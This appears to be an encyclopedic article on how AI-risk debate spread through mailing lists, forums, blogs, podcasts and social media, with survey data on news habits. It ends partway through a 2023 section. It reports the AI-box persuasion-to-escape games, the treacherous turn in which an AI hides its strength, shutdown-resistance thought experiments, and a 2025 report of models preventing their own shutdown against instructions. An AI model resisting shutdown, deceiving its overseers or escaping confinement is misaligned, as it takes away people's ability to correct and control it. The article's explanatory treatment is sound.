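# Public awareness and debate about AI risks outside official and media channels

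## Who speaks about AI risk, and how influence on the public is studied

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought only humans could do, such as writing, programming or recognising faces. People have argued in public about its dangers for decades, and much of that argument took place outside governments, companies and newspapers. From the 1990s people used mailing lists and forums, then blogs, and later podcasts, newsletters, YouTube and TikTok videos and posts on X (formerly Twitter). Participants include computer scientists, philosophers, investors, employees of AI companies and video makers with no technical training. Some warn that AI could end human life, while others regard that warning as a distraction or a sales pitch.

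### Official, established and independent channels

Official channels are governments, companies and institutes speaking as organizations, through a law, a press release or a company's safety report. Established outlets are newspapers, broadcasters, news agencies and magazines with professional editors and a corrections process. An independent commentator is someone who publishes about AI to their own audience without an established outlet's editors. A creator is an independent commentator who works mainly in video or short social posts.

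Whether a piece falls outside official and media channels can be judged by who, besides the author, could have stopped it from appearing and who has to correct it if it is wrong. This is a better test than the piece's size or quality.

Suppose a researcher at an AI laboratory (the usual term for a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that builds the most advanced systems) writes on a personal X account that the next model is frightening. If nobody at the company approved the post, the researcher is an independent commentator. Readers will still reasonably give the post extra weight because of where the researcher works. But the researcher may also own shares in the company or have signed a contract that limits what employees can disclose, so "independent" means only that the company had no editorial control over the post. A chief executive who announces a product from a personal account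 is speaking for the company, so that post counts as an official channel.

*Hard Fork*, a podcast *The New York Times* launched in 2022, counts as an established outlet because the newspaper's editors and corrections process apply to it, even though its hosts joke and speculate much as independent podcasters do. Timothy B. Lee, who once wrote for *The Washington Post*, counts as an independent commentator because he controls his newsletter, *Understanding AI*. He may check facts exactly as he did before, but no outside editor can refuse an article.

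It helps to classify pieces of work rather than people, because some people work both in traditional media and outside it. Jan Böhmermann, a German satirist, presents a weekly programme with the public broadcaster ZDF and co-hosts a popular podcast. The Reuters Institute's *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026) calls such figures "hybrid journalist creators" and finds them mostly in northern Europe. In the United States, by contrast, many of the creators whom Americans name most, such as Tucker Carlson and Don Lemon, are former television anchors who left for online platforms.

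Publications can also change category. Bari Weiss, a former *New York Times* editor, founded *The Free Press* as an independent venture, and CBS later bought it for an estimated $150 million, according to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). *The Washington Post*, the *Daily Mail* and others have set up their own "creator labs". A label therefore applies to a piece as of its publication date and may no longer fit the same person or outlet a year later.

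### What people disagree about

The largest claim in the debate concerns existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so they cannot be sure what aims a system has picked up. Alignment is the problem of making a system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. The fear is that alignment could fail in a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Such a system would have a reason to resist correction, since correction would stop it from reaching its aims, and it might well succeed.

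Many participants in the debate state a p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. This estimate is a judgement, since there is no series of past cases from which to calculate it. Two people who both say 10% may have different catastrophes or timeframes in mind.

Other worries do not depend on superintelligence. AI may take over office work faster than people can find new jobs. Criminals or states may misuse it to break into computer networks or design a pathogen. A system trained on past loan, hiring or policing decisions can repeat the bias in them. Some people instead fear a financial bubble, in which companies spend and borrow for data centres, the income falls short, and the losses reach lenders and ordinary savers. Supporters expect AI to bring benefits, above all new medicines and faster science, and if they are right,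 delaying it would also harm people.

Four camps recur in public debate about AI risk. AI safety groups, meaning nonprofits, funders and campaigns, are mainly concerned about catastrophe from advanced AI. Present-harms critics hold that existing harms such as bias, surveillance and labour abuses deserve the attention given to extinction. Hype sceptics hold that claims about both the promised benefits and the feared catastrophes overstate what AI can do. Accelerationists want AI developed faster and regard most warnings as harmful.

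These camps differ on more than how worried they are about AI. Safety groups and accelerationists tend to agree that AI will become enormously powerful, but disagree about whether its builders can keep control of it and how much would be lost by waiting. Hype sceptics reject the premise those two share. Present-harms critics can leave the question of future power open, because their complaint is that time legislators spend on extinction is taken from problems such as face-recognition systems already in use. That complaint depends on worry about one danger crowding out worry about another, which researchers can test. Many people also fit two camps at once. For example, someone can fear extinction and still think that AI shares are overpriced.

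### Four ideas from media research

Gatekeeping is the process by which editors decide what gets published. In a classic 1950 study, David Manning White followed one wire editor at an American newspaper and found that the editor rejected about nine-tenths of the agency copy he received. In 2005, an editor who thought that machines destroying humanity was a subject for science fiction could likewise have rejected an article about it, but the author could have posted it on an online forum that evening.

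Independent channels also have gatekeepers, the companies that write ranking software. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, surveyed 5,153 adults in August 2025. Among those who regularly got news from influencers on social media, 69% mostly happened to come across it and 31% went looking for it (*News Influencers Fact Sheet*, 2025). Platforms can also decide to show more news. Meta announced in 2025 that it would do so on Facebook, and the Reuters Institute thinks this probably explains part of the rise in Facebook's use for news in 2026.

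Agenda-setting is a medium's influence on which subjects people think about, as distinct from what they conclude. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw coined the term after interviewing 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. The issues those voters ranked as important closely matched those that received the most news coverage. A podcast on whether AI could escape human control could likewise lead a listener to think about the question, even if the listener decides that AI could not escape.

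Framing means presenting a subject so that certain causes, stakes or remedies stand out. Commentators can frame the same event differently without getting any facts wrong. If a company dismisses a thousand call-centre workers and cites AI, one commentator may present this as the first wave of mass unemployment, which suggests retraining or a tax as the remedy. Another may present it as ordinary cost-cutting with AI as a fashionable excuse, which suggests a remedy in labour law. An accelerationist may describe it as cheaper service for millions of customers.

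In the two-step flow, ideas reach the public through trusted individuals. Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues proposed it after studying voters in Erie County, Ohio, in 1940, where many people had picked up campaign arguments from acquaintances who followed the news closely. Similarly, a software engineer might read an AI safety newsletter and explain it to her parents. The newsletter's audience figures would not include them because they never open it.

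Researchers cannot see much of that second step. Elisa Shearer found in *How Do Americans Engage With News Online?* (2026) that most Americans chat privately about news online but only about a quarter post publicly. Creators may also act as the well-informed acquaintance, although people give more practical reasons for following them than that comparison suggests. Of the Americans who regularly get news from influencers, 54% told Pew that help in understanding events was a major reason, while 49% named authenticity and only 23% named a feeling of connection.

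Testing these ideas takes several kinds of evidence, and each has limits. Researchers can compare the timing of coverage with the timing of changes in opinion, but polls on attitudes to AI can show that opinion changed without showing who changed it. Researchers can also run an experiment in which they show a video to randomly chosen people and compare them with people who did not see it. This establishes the short-term effect of that one video, but not whether the effect lasts or whether the same people would have chosen to watch. Outside experiments, overlapping audiences make it harder to identify causes. The Reuters Institute found that people who get news from creators consume more traditional news than the average respondent. If such a person begins to worry about AI, either a podcast or a newspaper could be the cause.

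### Where people get their news

The widest recent evidence is the Digital News Report (Reuters Institute, 2026), based on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. For the first time, social media and video networks were the most widely used source of news, at 54%, ahead of television at 52% and news organisations' own websites and apps at 51%. News podcasts reached 11%, the same as a year earlier.

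Americans report heavier use of podcasts, at least when the question is broad. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,166 adults in late August 2026 for its *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026). Of these, 59% said they at least sometimes got news from social media, 34% from email newsletters, 32% from podcasts and 15% from AI chatbots. The podcast figure was 22% in 2020 but did not change between 2025 and 2026, while the social media figure rose six percentage points in that year.

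Estimates for creators vary far more, mostly because surveys ask different questions. Pew asks about "news influencers", whom it defines as people with a large following who often post about news or political or social issues. The Reuters Institute separates creators who focus on news from entertainers who sometimes discuss it. The Media Insight Project, an American survey described by the blog Media Confidential in *More Americans Getting Some News From Independent Creators* (2026), included teenagers and asked about getting at least some news from influencers or independent creators.

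| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults, August 2025 | Regularly gets news from news influencers | 21% |
| Reuters Institute | 48 markets, 2026 | Saw news from news-focused creators in the past week | 27% |
| Reuters Institute | 48 markets, 2026 | The same, with entertainers included | 46% |
| Media Insight Project, in Media Confidential | US teenagers and adults, 2026 | Gets at least some news from influencers or independent creators | 57% |
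| Reuters Institute | 48 markets, 2026 | News-focused creators meet most or all news needs | 13% |
| Reuters Institute | 48 markets, 2026 | News-focused creators meet all news needs | 3% |

The most defensible reading of the 57% and 3% figures is that a large minority of people hear from creators, but very few hear only from them. Quoting just the first figure would make creators look dominant, and quoting just the second would make them look marginal. Age matters more than any other trait Pew measured. Among Americans under 30, 38% regularly got news from influencers, compared with 8% of those aged 65 and over. Republicans and Democrats barely differed.

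News use on TikTok doesn't always grow, even among young people. The share of under-30s who regularly get news there fell from 43% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, while the share of all adults held at 20%, as Katerina Eva Matsa reported in *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* (2026). The Reuters Institute puts TikTok news use in the United States at 10%, which is another reason not to compare figures from different surveys. When a big story breaks, 36% of Americans turn first to a news organisation they prefer and 19% to social media, according to Pew's *Americans turn to news organizations, search engines and social media*, based on a December 2025 survey.

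The 54% includes people who watch BBC clips on TikTok, so it doesn't measure how many people use independent commentators on social media. These questions were also about news in general, so the answers don't show how many people first heard of a particular AI danger from a podcast.

### What views, downloads and subscribers measure

The other common evidence of reach is the published count of views or downloads. A view means that a video started or ran for some minimum time, under rules that vary by platform and change over the years. Since 2025, YouTube has counted a view each time a Short, its brief vertical format, starts or replays, with no minimum watch time. One person can produce many views, and watching for two seconds can count as much as watching the whole video. A podcast download shows that an app fetched a file, which many apps do automatically for new episodes, whether or not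 anyone plays them.

Subscriber counts show how many people signed up, perhaps years ago. Pew notes in its *Local News Fact Sheet* that many people who get newsletters don't read most of them. Adding up followers across platforms can also count the same person more than once. The Brazilian creator Felipe Neto has 80 million followers across several platforms, by the Reuters Institute's count, but a fan who follows him on three of them is counted three times.

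These numbers can still show that one video got far more views than another on the same platform in the same month, or that a channel's audience is growing. They don't show who watched, whether those people believed what they heard, or whether it was true. In December 2025 the American YouTuber Nick Shirley posted a video alleging fraud at Somali-run childcare centres in Minnesota. It drew more than 100 million views and led to federal investigations, despite what the Reuters Institute calls limited evidence. Vice President J. D. Vance had amplified the video, so the view count alone cannot explain the investigations.

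In its 2024 study, Pew defined influencers as people who regularly post about current events and have more than 100,000 followers, according to NewsNation's *1 in 5 get news from social media influencers*. This definition excludes a forum writer with 5,000 readers, even if those readers include engineers at AI laboratories and the reporters who cover those laboratories.

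## 1990s to 2022: mailing lists, forums, blogs and the first popular explainers

Before 2014, few people outside a handful of email lists, forums and research institutes discussed whether a superintelligence would obey its makers. The participants numbered in the hundreds and later the thousands, but they worked out many of the examples that podcasters and newspapers would use a decade later.

### The Extropians and SL4

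The Extropians were technological optimists, many of them libertarians, who hoped that science would let people live indefinitely and settle space. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, as the group grew from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred, according to *The Subculture*. According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, members of the institute's email list included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the economist Robin Hanson, the cryptographer Hal Finney, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI. By the same project's count, the surviving archive holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 messages a day.

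The list's earliest years are missing because it began as a paid, private service whose members could not copy posts to outsiders, and nobody published an archive. When another member explained this in June 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) replied largely in capitals in a post titled *Re: Nextropians*, comparing the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria.

Posts to Cypherpunks, a neighbouring list about cryptography, record some of what happened on the Extropians list in those years. The Extropians had custom software that let members hide threads. Richard Kennaway, who read both lists, mentioned in *Re: META* (1993) that he had nearly typed the "exclude" command on the wrong one. By late 1993 members were complaining about noise, so the list tried rating posters and limiting how many messages each could send. Tim May, who had left the list by the time he wrote *Noise and the Nature of Mailing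 Lists* (1996) and was not a neutral observer, called these measures "cures that were worse than the problem". The list had certainly gone quiet, though. *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, a count that Wilson (1994) forwarded to Cypherpunks, shows that 21 people posted 24 messages between 23 May and 3 June.

The list dropped its fee around 1995 and strangers joined. Burch (1998), in *META*, set out the rules that followed. Members could file a complaint only about a specific message, after trying to settle the matter privately. The institute could expel anyone, and an expelled member could appeal to a panel if the institute found volunteers to serve on it. There was no voting. Readers who disagreed with a message wrote back, usually quoting the disputed lines and answering beneath them.

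In 1998 members applied this method to the singularity, the novelist Vernor Vinge's term for the point at which smarter-than-human machines make the future unpredictable. Finney (1998) objected that this unpredictability had limits, because even if humans were like ants beside such machines, ants can predict some of what humans do. Five years later Bostrom cited the published discussion in an academic paper, which helped the argument reach philosophers outside the mailing list.

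Yudkowsky wanted a more selective list. In his 1999 proposal, *LIST: Singularitarians*, he promised to screen candidates and ask each for a summary of their first post, so that "a bunch of enthusiastic idiots" would not drive serious people away. In *History of ExI and Foresight?*, he asked the Extropians how earlier institutes had found their funders and volunteers. The first email on his new list, SL4, went out on 6 February 2000, and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was founded that July, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. SL4 stood for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how strange a future a person could discuss calmly.

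People also used the mailing lists to get drafts reviewed. In April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) invited comments in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* on a 740-kilobyte draft about how to build an AI that would stay benevolent. A journal would probably have rejected a draft that long by an author without a degree.

### The AI-box experiment

People on the lists often proposed keeping a powerful AI on a sealed computer with only a text link to its programmers. Yudkowsky thought it would persuade them to release it. Sceptics answered that they could always refuse. In 2002 he offered to test this by playing the AI himself. A sceptic would act as gatekeeper, talk to him in a private chat for at least two hours, and win $10 for not letting him out.

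Yudkowsky (2002) reports in *AI-Box Experiments* that he played the AI against two gatekeepers, Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, for $20. Both let him out. The protocol he then published barred the AI player from offering real money or making real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper didn't count as a win, since the gatekeeper had to decide voluntarily. The gatekeeper could resist by any means short of walking away, including plain stubbornness.

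Neither player could reveal what they had said. When a list member asked for the transcripts, Yudkowsky refused because readers would say "I wouldn't have been convinced by that". Sceptics argued from what they could imagine, but two people who had imagined the same thing had lost to a human opponent. The secrecy did much to make the game persuasive, because without a transcript nobody could point to the gatekeeper's mistake and promise to avoid it.

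It also made the game poor evidence. Michael Wiik, another list member, called the exercise ridiculous, since someone playing a dishonest AI could lie about following the rules. Yudkowsky replied that only the gatekeeper could announce a release, so cheating would need the gatekeeper's consent. That answers Wiik's objection, but the results could have other explanations, since both gatekeepers came from the same small circle and had almost nothing to lose. Yudkowsky later played three more games, after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the other two and stopped. The gatekeeper who lost to him in that first game still favoured boxing dangerous systems, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win.

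On his own page, Yudkowsky calls the results of the chat-room games "strictly anecdotal evidence". Bostrom (2003) made a stronger claim in the conference paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, citing the first two games as "preliminary experimental evidence" that a confined superintelligence could persuade its handlers to release it.

### Paperclips

The same paper contains the best-known example in the field, in which programmers make a mistake in a superintelligence's goal system and its top goal becomes making paperclips. The superintelligence then turns first the Earth and later parts of space into paperclip factories. Yudkowsky had mentioned on the Extropians list in March 2003, some months before Bostrom presented the paper, an AI that makes endless paperclips. Bostrom may have written his version before Yudkowsky's post, so it remains unsettled who thought of the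 example first.

The paperclip example appealed to people who were tired of films about robot revolts, because nothing in it depends on hatred or ambition. It also separates intelligence from good sense about what is worth doing, which many people assume go together. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* explains that paperclips suited the purpose because nobody fears them or cares much about them. Bostrom has said he does not expect this particular disaster.

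Yudkowsky has since said that readers drew the wrong lesson. He had meant that people might give the machine a sensible goal but that its training or internal workings would produce a different one, which happens to be best satisfied by tiny objects of no value. In the popular version, people give the machine a foolish instruction and it obeys too well. Careful instructions would help with that problem but not with the one he meant. The forum's wiki now calls his version the "squiggle maximizer", though few people outside the forum use the term.

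Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, criticized a related example, in which an AI trained to make people smile fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk* he objected that the machine in the story is clever enough to conquer a galaxy yet unable to tell a drawing from a person. The usual answer is that it could tell them apart and still pursue the drawings if its goal rewarded them. The disagreement is about whether understanding what people meant gives a machine any reason to do it. Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about this on SL4 and by email without agreeing.

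### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

In November 2006 Hanson and Yudkowsky became the main writers of *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about errors in human reasoning. In 2008 they debated there how fast an AI could improve itself. Yudkowsky argued that a system able to rewrite its own code might pass from below human ability to far above it so quickly that one project would get ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson replied that past growth had come from many small innovations spread across an economy, so he expected many competing systems. The slang term for the fast scenario, "foom", remained in use. When MIRI published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), both men still held their positions.

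Yudkowsky moved his posts to a new site, LessWrong, in March 2009, according to the EA Forum. (The forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good.) LessWrong arranged the posts into "sequences" for newcomers to read in order.

Anyone could register and comment. Members voted posts and comments up or down, and the votes a member received added up to a score called karma. In the early years a member needed 20 karma to publish an article, and the site hid comments that fell too far below zero. After a relaunch in 2017, votes from members with high karma counted for more. In 2022 the site added a separate vote for agreement on comments, so a reader could mark a comment as well argued and still disagree with it.

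This system favoured people who had read the earlier material and could use its terms. A newcomer who thought the subject absurd would struggle to earn 20 points. But members rewarded criticism in a form they respected. For years the most upvoted post on the site was a long, unfavourable assessment of Yudkowsky's institute by Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

The forum also changed how people argued about AI. Once someone had named an idea in a post, later writers linked to it instead of repeating the reasoning. This saved time and let arguments accumulate over years, but it also made the discussion hard for outsiders to follow, and a link could close an argument that deserved more discussion. Members had running jokes about their examples. According to the forum's wiki, an account named Clippy posted in character as a paperclip maximizer trying to reason with humans.

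The LessWrong community surveyed itself most years. About 1,200 people answered in 2012, nearly all of them men and most of them young. More of them picked an engineered pandemic than hostile AI as the most likely cause of a catastrophe that kills most of humanity, so the forum's reputation for being obsessed with killer AI was only partly deserved at the time.

Participation in the forum's survey peaked at more than 3,000 in 2016 and had dropped to 558 by 2023, according to Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site. These figures are a poor guide to the forum's size. In 2016 the organisers also sought answers from readers of offshoot blogs. The forum's own activity had already fallen to a fraction of its earlier level by 2015, according to EA Forum, partly because Yudkowsky had turned to writing fiction. Activity recovered after the relaunch.

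### Why a machine might resist being switched off

One argument spread through nearly all of these places and then reached the public. Suppose a system chooses actions by predicting how far each will advance its goal, and it can predict what happens if someone turns it off. For most goals, it will predict less progress if it is turned off. It will therefore favor actions that prevent the shutdown, even without any fear of death, unless something else in the goal outweighs them.

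In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), the finished version of the draft that the Extropians saw, Yudkowsky called survival a "convergent subgoal", one that appears under many different final goals. He attached conditions that most later versions of the argument dropped. A system whose task stays done once finished has no reason to survive afterward. A system that aims to end itself will not try to survive. In general, a system benefits from the existence of *some* capable entity with its goals, so a copy would do as well. He concluded that convergent subgoals were "not a killer problem", because a well-designed goal would override them.

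Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave a memorable version of the idea at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. He said that a robot whose only goal is to play chess will resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. It will behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", according to the transcript he approved (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). He also gave a reason to expect such machines. In economic theory, an agent with inconsistent preferences can waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles. A machine that can edit itself would remove such inconsistencies and so become more like the goal-maximiser in the argument.

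Omohundro (2008) called these tendencies drives in *The basic AI drives*, the paper behind the talk. The word was convenient, but it suggests an urge, while the argument requires only calculation. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he mentioned exceptions with "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but thought them irrelevant to most real systems. He also recalled that audience members had stood up, red-faced, and shouted at him, although his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the idea.

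In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro used the chess robot example to answer engineers who say "We can always unplug it!" The American political blog Hot Air quoted that passage under the headline *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014), adding that better reasoning would only make a robot readier to "fight you to the death". Omohundro had been arguing for careful design, and "uprising" implies a rebellious motive, which the chess robot was meant to lack.

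Bostrom (2012) put the argument into academic form in *The Superintelligent Will*, which defended two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means, such as survival and resources. His book *Superintelligence*, published in Britain in July 2014, combined the two to argue that if a superintelligence could have almost any goal, and almost any goal gives it reason to resist interference and gather resources, then catastrophe looks like the default. Bostrom noted that convergence holds for a wide range of goals and situations, but not all of them. He also added the "treacherous turn", in which a weak machine that expects to be switched off for bad behaviour has reason to behave well until it is strong.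 This makes the argument harder to test, since good behaviour would no longer be reassuring.

In January 2015 Tim Urban retold Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in two long posts, illustrated with stick figures, on his blog Wait But Why. His main character is Turry, an AI built to write notes in convincing handwriting. Her makers connect her to the internet for an hour. A month later everyone on Earth is dead, and Turry goes on to fill space with notes. Urban kept Bostrom's central point that the AI's goal never changes. He also kept what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, as Turry hides her intelligence until she is ready to act.

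Much of the uncertainty disappeared, though, because the story showed readers a single course of events where Bostrom had argued about a range of them. Urban also called the machine "she" and gave her a plan, which brought back some of the human character that earlier writers had tried to remove. But he gave the hopeful side more room than most retellings did, and described humanity as walking along a beam with extinction on one side and immortality on the other.

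Gizmodo reprinted the essay, and Guan (2015), writing for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, recommended it in *Wait But Why* as "a perfect primer for the layperson". Knowledge at Wharton named Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg as fans of the blog. This shows that some powerful people read Urban, but not how many ordinary readers finished a two-part essay the length of a short book, or what they thought of it.

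The next important retelling came in videos by Robert Miles, a British computer science graduate. He explained AI safety on Computerphile, a popular YouTube channel with ties to the University of Nottingham, and started his own channel in 2017. In a Computerphile video that year, he imagined a robot that gets a reward for making tea. A baby is in its path, so you reach for the stop button, but the robot fights you off because being stopped would prevent it from making tea. If you make the reward for being stopped equal to the reward for tea, the robot immediately presses the button itself because that is quicker. If you make the reward for being stopped slightly smaller, it fights you again. If you put the button out of its reach, it has a reason to alarm you into pressing it.

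Miles's explanation left out less than Urban's. Unlike the chess robot example, it also showed the obvious repairs failing one after another, which is what had led researchers to regard this as a technical problem. *Shutdown problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016) described the same difficulty for specialists, with coffee in place of tea. But the video assumes that the tea robot has an explicit numerical score for its goal, and systems trained on examples might not work that way.

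Miles's later videos covered research papers in similar detail, including work on the possibility that a trained system ends up with a goal nobody chose. Volunteers from his audience wrote answers to common questions, which grew into the website AISafety.info. His channel was small compared with YouTube's entertainment channels, but for several years it was the main one for people who wanted more than a news item on AI risk. Funders later scored newer creators alongside it.

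Critics raised different objections to Omohundro's argument. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argued that a chess program searches only among chess moves and its goal has no meaning outside the game, so it cannot search for ways to protect its power supply. This is true of chess programs, so Omohundro's claim applies only to systems that model the wider world and their own place in it. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* argued that the idea treats machines too much like evolved animals, when designers can give them conditional goals under outside control. The tea robot example partly answers this by showing how easily such conditions can go wrong.

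The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the thesis, asking what agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. Gallow found some bias towards preserving one's desires and keeping options open, but not towards everything on Bostrom's list, and thought this a weak reason to expect catastrophe. Direct evidence came later, when Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reported in 2025 that the research group Palisade had seen models prevent their own shutdown despite explicit instructions to allow it. Those models had learned from text that includes two decades of writing about machines resisting shutdown, so the result alone does not show that they resisted for the reasons Omohundro gave.

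### What newspapers were printing

Newspaper coverage of AI over the same years was more optimistic. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz searched about three million *New York Times* articles published from January 1986 to mid-2016. They extracted some 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI and paid crowd workers to judge how optimistic each was and which hopes or fears it raised. Coverage of AI rose sharply after 2009, and optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the period. But fear of losing control of AI became more common in the last few years of the period, reaching more than three times its 1980s share of AI articles.

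That rise could mean that the forums' arguments were spreading, but it could also have other causes. AI had begun to improve quickly at recognising images and speech. In December 2014 Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race, and Musk was giving similar warnings. An editor could report these warnings without having heard of LessWrong. The study also covers only one newspaper, and Horvitz was a senior researcher at Microsoft, which was developing AI.

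Forum ideas did reach magazines, though the magazines kept some distance from them. *The New Yorker* profiled Bostrom in *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) and credited him with bringing order to ideas from a "half-crazy Internet ecosystem". In June 2016, *The Economist* explained the paperclip maximiser before turning to other worries, in an article that Innovation Toronto reposted as *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*.

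Ordinary social media posts were not much like LessWrong either. *Tweeting AI* (Manikonda and Kambhampati, 2017) compared about 200,000 tweets on AI from February 2017, by 33,000 users, with tweets by 9,851 people whom it classed as AI experts. Both groups were mainly positive, according to a software count of emotional words. General users tweeted most about the effects of automation on the future, the subject of 37% of their AI tweets. Experts scored higher than general users for both positive words (3.25 against 0.82) and negative words (0.60 against 0.25). The paper concluded that experts were more negative, but its figures do not clearly support this, because the experts' balance of emotional words was more positive.

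Companies set much of the agenda for British news about AI. For *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of the Reuters Institute examined 760 articles about AI that six mainstream outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles concerned industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the people quoted or cited came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and about six times as many as from government. Nearly 12% of the articles mentioned Musk. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about economics and international competition, and left-leaning ones more about bias and privacy.

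So a reader in 2018 was far more likely to meet AI as a new product than as a danger to humanity. The statistician David Donoho rejects the idea of a coming singularity but thinks the small communities mattered greatly. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he argued that the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Yudkowsky had "prepared the way" by spreading their interpretation for years while sceptics did not bother to spread another. As a result, he argued, people had a ready-made story for ChatGPT when it appeared in late 2022. This is plausible, and Donoho, as an opponent, has no reason to flatter them, but he did not measure who had heard that story.

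### Slate Star Codex and *The New York Times*

As LessWrong declined, many of its readers moved to Slate Star Codex, a blog that the psychiatrist Scott Alexander had started in 2013. Alexander wrote about medicine, politics and AI risk under his first and middle names. In 2020 Cade Metz, a technology reporter at *The New York Times*, began an article about the blog and its readers. That June Alexander deleted the site and left a post saying the newspaper intended to print his surname.

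Alexander objected because he did not want patients to find his opinions when they looked up their doctor, and he feared for his job. Some readers had already sent him death threats. He said Metz had described the planned article as mostly favourable, which made using his surname seem even less necessary. Thousands of people signed a petition supporting him, and he urged readers to complain politely to the editor responsible.

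The newspaper regarded the surname as an ordinary fact about an influential person. Reporters normally name the people they write about and rarely make exceptions, since anyone with power would like to choose what is printed about them. Alexander's surname was also not much of a secret, because he had let it appear with his writing before and a determined reader could find it quickly. To the newspaper, thousands of angry readers seemed to be trying to pressure a reporter over an article nobody had yet seen.

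Alexander left his job, opened his own practice and returned in January 2021 with a new blog, *Astral Codex Ten*, where he published his surname himself. The *Times* article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", came out on 13 February. Metz presented the blog as a way to understand how people building powerful technology thought, and traced links between its community and two leading AI laboratories, DeepMind and OpenAI. He also wrote that the blog gave room to people with extreme views, and that Alexander had aligned himself in one post with Charles Murray, a political scientist known for writing about race and IQ. Alexander replied that the post agreed with Murray about poverty, not race, and that the article had combined unrelated passages to make him look bad.

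Alexander had the better case on the Murray passage, because readers would naturally have assumed that the agreement concerned race. But the article's main subject was legitimate, since a small online community did have close ties to people who were building AI, and the public had good reason to want to know about it. The two sides also worked by different rules. Bloggers in Alexander's circle expected critics to quote an argument in full and answer it, as members of the old lists had done, while newspaper reporters decide for themselves what matters about a subject. Many of Alexander's readers concluded from the article that they couldn't trust reporters with their ideas, and some journalists saw the campaign against it as proof that the community couldn't tolerate scrutiny.

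## 2023: how the extinction argument moved from podcasts and X into the news

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anyone with a web browser could type a question and get a fluent answer. By January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, a total that TikTok took nine months to reach, according to Koonchanok, Pan and Jang's *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter* (2023).

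Direct use changed who joined the debate. Most people who had argued about AI risk before then had come to it by reading long posts about machines that did not exist. Now teachers had to deal with homework written by chatbots, and lawyers could ask a chatbot for a contract and check it for mistakes. In *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023) measured interest in generative AI across occupations. They collected about three million English tweets about ChatGPT and similar tools, posted up to 26 March 2023, and took users' occupations from their profiles. They then compared each occupation's share of the people tweeting about these tools with its share of a random sample of Twitter users. Lawyers, teachers and salespeople were all overrepresented, and of the 30 occupations studied, only streamers were underrepresented.

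Few of these newcomers were discussing extinction, but seeing a machine do something unexpected gave them a reason to listen to people who said they knew what would come next.

### What *Bankless* listeners heard

On 20 February 2023 Bankless (2023), a podcast about cryptocurrency, premiered an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky on YouTube. An undated copy of the video's page shows 294,537 views, not counting people who listened in podcast apps. The hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, had planned to talk about ChatGPT and what might follow it. Yudkowsky said ChatGPT itself posed no danger, then explained why he expected a later system to kill everyone. Hoffman said afterwards that they had dropped their agenda because nothing else on it seemed to matter. Adams recorded a warning for the start of the episode and admitted that he did not know enough to disagree. The long interview gave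 Yudkowsky time to make an argument with at least six steps, each of which has critics.

He began with what a superintelligence could do. An investor can't reliably outguess the price of Microsoft shares, because the price already reflects whatever the investor knows. A chess player can't improve on a move by Stockfish, a leading chess program. A superintelligence, he argued, would have that advantage over all of humanity in every kind of thinking. Critics answer that chess is an unusually easy case, because a program has all the rules and can play itself millions of times, while even a brilliant biologist has to run experiments and wait for the results.

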